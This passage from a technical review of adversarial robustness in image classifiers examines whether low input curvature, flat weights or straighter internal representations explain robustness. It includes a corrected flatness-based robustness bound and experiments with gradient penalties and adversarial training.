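| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 16.1% |
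| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 16.2% |
| LCNN | 22.0 | 1,144 | 17.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 39.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 38.1% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 45.0% |
| LCNN and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 42.7% |

The first three networks have steep gradients. Softplus with weight decay reduced the Hessian to about a sixth of its ordinary size but left robustness unchanged. The LCNN, the low-curvature design from the section on smooth networks, reduced it by a similar amount, and its robustness rose by 1.6 points.

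In the other four networks, the gradient is about half as large. Adding the LCNN design to the gradient penalty cut the Hessian to a fifth of its size and raised accuracy by 4.6 points, even though the gradient became slightly larger. This is the best evidence in the table that curvature has its own effect on robustness.

The gradient has a much larger effect than curvature. CURE and the LCNN have Hessians of similar size, but CURE's gradient is less than half as large and its accuracy is 21 points higher. The gradient penalty also reduced the Hessian more than CURE did, although it doesn't penalize curvature. An experiment that applies only one of these penalties therefore can't show whether the smaller gradient or the lower curvature made the network more robust.

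These figures are averages over test images and may hide large differences between images. With a loss gap of 1, the quadratic model's lower bound on the distance to the boundary is 0.015 using the ordinary network's averages and 0.030 using those of the softplus network with weight decay. Yet under an attack of size 0.1, the ordinary network still correctly classified about half of the images it had originally classified correctly. A minority of images with extreme curvature may dominate the average. The table also omits margins and covers only small attacks. Curvature might matter more at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, where the ℓ2 length of a perturbation can reach 1.74.

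### Equal curvature, unequal robustness

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues provide the reverse comparison. Their two robust Swin transformers, one trained with a gradient penalty and the other adversarially, had the same average gradient size on ImageNet (0.31) and nearly the same normalized curvature (2.15 and 2.17). But the adversarially trained network was 4.5 points more accurate under AutoAttack, so average curvature at the images can't explain the difference.

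Part of the explanation is that curvature rises faster around the images in the penalized network, as the section on smooth networks described. Curvature also varies more between images in that network. The standard deviation of the Hessian's size was 3.25, compared with 1.71 in the adversarially trained network, so the penalized network probably has more images with very high curvature. Those images could greatly affect robustness. In a published adversarially trained Swin transformer, the sum of the absolute slopes averaged 11 on images where PGD failed and 76 on those where it succeeded.

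Moving the gradient penalty to randomly perturbed images and training for ten more epochs raised robust accuracy only slightly, from 51.66% to 52.04%. Random noise rarely points in the most curved directions, so this training may have missed the places where the gradient grows fastest.

Srinivas and colleagues make a stronger theoretical claim, that low curvature is *necessary* for ℓ2 robustness. They prove an upper limit on how much the output can change, given the gradient and the largest normalized curvature. This implies that a small gradient and low curvature are together *sufficient*, but it doesn't rule out a robust network with high curvature. For example, a margin of 1 + 50x² has a second derivative of 100 and never reaches zero. Low curvature alone isn't sufficient either, because linear classifiers have no curvature and can still be fragile. Yu and colleagues also found that activations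 with too little curvature reduced robustness.

### From flat weights to robust inputs

Flatness in the weights has a separate causal argument, which Walter and colleagues tried to turn into a theorem. They split a network into a feature extractor φ and a last layer with weights w, which turns the features into class scores. Their measure of relative sharpness is the squared size of w times the trace of the loss's Hessian with respect to w. For cross-entropy it equals

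κ = ‖w‖²·‖φ(x)‖²·Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. A flat network has a small κ.

The proof assumes that φ has a Lipschitz constant L, that the feature vector is never shorter than some length ρ, that inputs have length at most 1, and that w is at a minimum of the loss. An attack of ℓ2 length α can then move the features by at most Lα, which is at most a fraction Δ = Lα/ρ of their length. The new features can be written as φ + ΔAφ, where A is a rotation or reflection. The last layer is linear, so

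w(φ + ΔAφ) = (w + ΔwA)φ.

Moving the input therefore has the same effect on the scores as changing the weights, and the loss's response to a change in weights is what flatness measures. A Taylor expansion bounds the rise in loss by a slope term, Δ‖w‖·‖∇_wℓ‖, plus a curvature term, ½Δ²κ, plus a remainder. Walter and colleagues drop the slope term because w is at a minimum. With N as the number of classes times the number of features, this leaves

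½Δ²κ + NL³Δ³/24.

Setting this equal to a tolerated rise in loss, τ, gives a radius within which the loss can't rise by more than τ. The radius grows as κ shrinks, but even at κ = 0 it is only (ρ/L²)·(24τ/N)^(1/3). For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, N is 10 × 512 = 5,120. With τ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the largest possible radius is 0.078 if L = 1 and 0.00078 if L = 10. In this sense flatness gives only local robustness, because κ describes the loss at one point and the remainder dominates further away.

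### The missing slope term

Opazo showed that dropping the slope term is invalid. At a minimum of the *average* training loss, the individual examples' gradients sum to zero, but none of them has to be zero. With cross-entropy and nonzero features, no finite weights make an individual example's gradient exactly zero.

His counterexample has one feature and three training examples, all at x = 1. Two have label 1 and the third has label 0, so the best fit gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving x from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.0023. The published formula bounds the rise at 0.000011, less than a two-hundredth of the actual rise. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula certifies a radius of 0.030, but the move of 0.01 is within that radius and raises the loss by more than the tolerance.

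The error also matters in trained networks. Opazo perturbed the last-layer features of five CIFAR-10 ResNets on 2,048 images. For perturbations of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss always rose by more than the formula's curvature term. At 0.1%, the omitted slope term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term.

His corrected bound restores the slope. If the features move by a distance d, the loss rises by at most

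‖g‖d + D²d²/8,

where g is the loss's gradient with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. The resulting radius has the same form as the lower bound in the quadratic model, with D²/4 in place of ν. In the counterexample it is 0.00043, about a seventieth of the radius in the original certificate. To apply the bound to inputs, one must divide the radius by a proven Lipschitz constant for the feature extractor, which is usually very large in an ordinary deep network.

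Weight flatness plays a smaller role in the corrected theorem. A flat loss doesn't guarantee even local robustness unless its slope is also small, and κ no longer appears in the bound.

### Flat, confident and wrong

Walter and colleagues' experiments also suggest that flatness does not cause robustness. They multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor s, which makes the network more confident without changing its answers. For large s, the loss stayed almost constant along the path of an attack and then rose sharply. The flat region was wider for some images than for others, but it ended before the answer changed. Scaling the weights doesn't move the decision boundary, so a loss that is flatter near the image has to rise more steeply near the boundary.

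Raising the scaling factor s from 1 to 100 increased accuracy under PGD from 0% to 93%. Yet adversarial examples for the original network still fooled every scaled version, so the greater flatness had only prevented PGD from finding them.

During an attack at 8/255, relative sharpness rose to a peak at the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero on the other side. Walter and colleagues call the region beyond the boundary the "Uncanny Valley", because the loss is as flat there as around a confidently correct answer. They also say that gradients nearly vanish there, but this isn't true of cross-entropy for the correct class. In the two-class case, at a margin of −10, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is 0.00005, while the slope is almost −1. The loss is nearly a steep straight line, so an attacker can keep raising it. A network can therefore be confidently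 wrong in a region of low curvature far from the data.

The difference in sharpness might help detect attacks. In a preliminary test on a WideResNet, a single threshold on relative sharpness separated original from adversarial images with 92% accuracy. An attacker who knew about the threshold could try to stop closer to the boundary, where sharpness is higher.

Adversarial training doesn't seem to work by flattening the loss in the weights. Walter and colleagues found that the trace of the Hessian was similar in an adversarially trained ResNet and an ordinary one, at about 1.0 and 0.6, although the robust network's loss stayed flat over much larger perturbations. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) reports larger top eigenvalues of the weight Hessian after adversarial training. It attributes these to an extra term in the Hessian of the attacked loss.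 This term depends on how the input gradient changes with the weights, and it can only add curvature. Adversarial training thus lowers curvature in the inputs while raising it in the weights. Stutz and colleagues found that flatter networks tend to be more robust, but they compared adversarially trained networks with one another and measured flatness relative to the size of the weights, so the findings don't conflict.

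### Straighter paths through a network

A third kind of "curvature" concerns a network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute from an input. The representations of successive video frames form a path, and its curvature is the average angle between one frame-to-frame step and the next. If three frames have the representations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the angle is zero, and if the third is (1, 1) instead, it is 90 degrees. This curvature does not measure how the loss bends or what happens within a small perturbation budget, so it is not evidence about the input Hessian.

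Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, found that adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter paths than ordinary ones, and most of them had straighter paths than the raw pixels. Among CIFAR-10 networks, those that straightened paths more tended to be more accurate under attack.

However, a network can be robust without producing straight paths. Adversarially trained segmentation networks, which label every pixel, produced only slightly straighter paths than ordinary ones, and these were still more curved than the paths of the pixels. A network whose first layers are modelled on the visual cortex also bent the paths strongly in its later layers, although earlier work had found it more robust than standard convolutional networks. Harrington and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, not robustness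 itself, straightens the paths, and only when stable representations help with the task. Straight paths therefore look more like a by-product of adversarial training than a cause of robustness.
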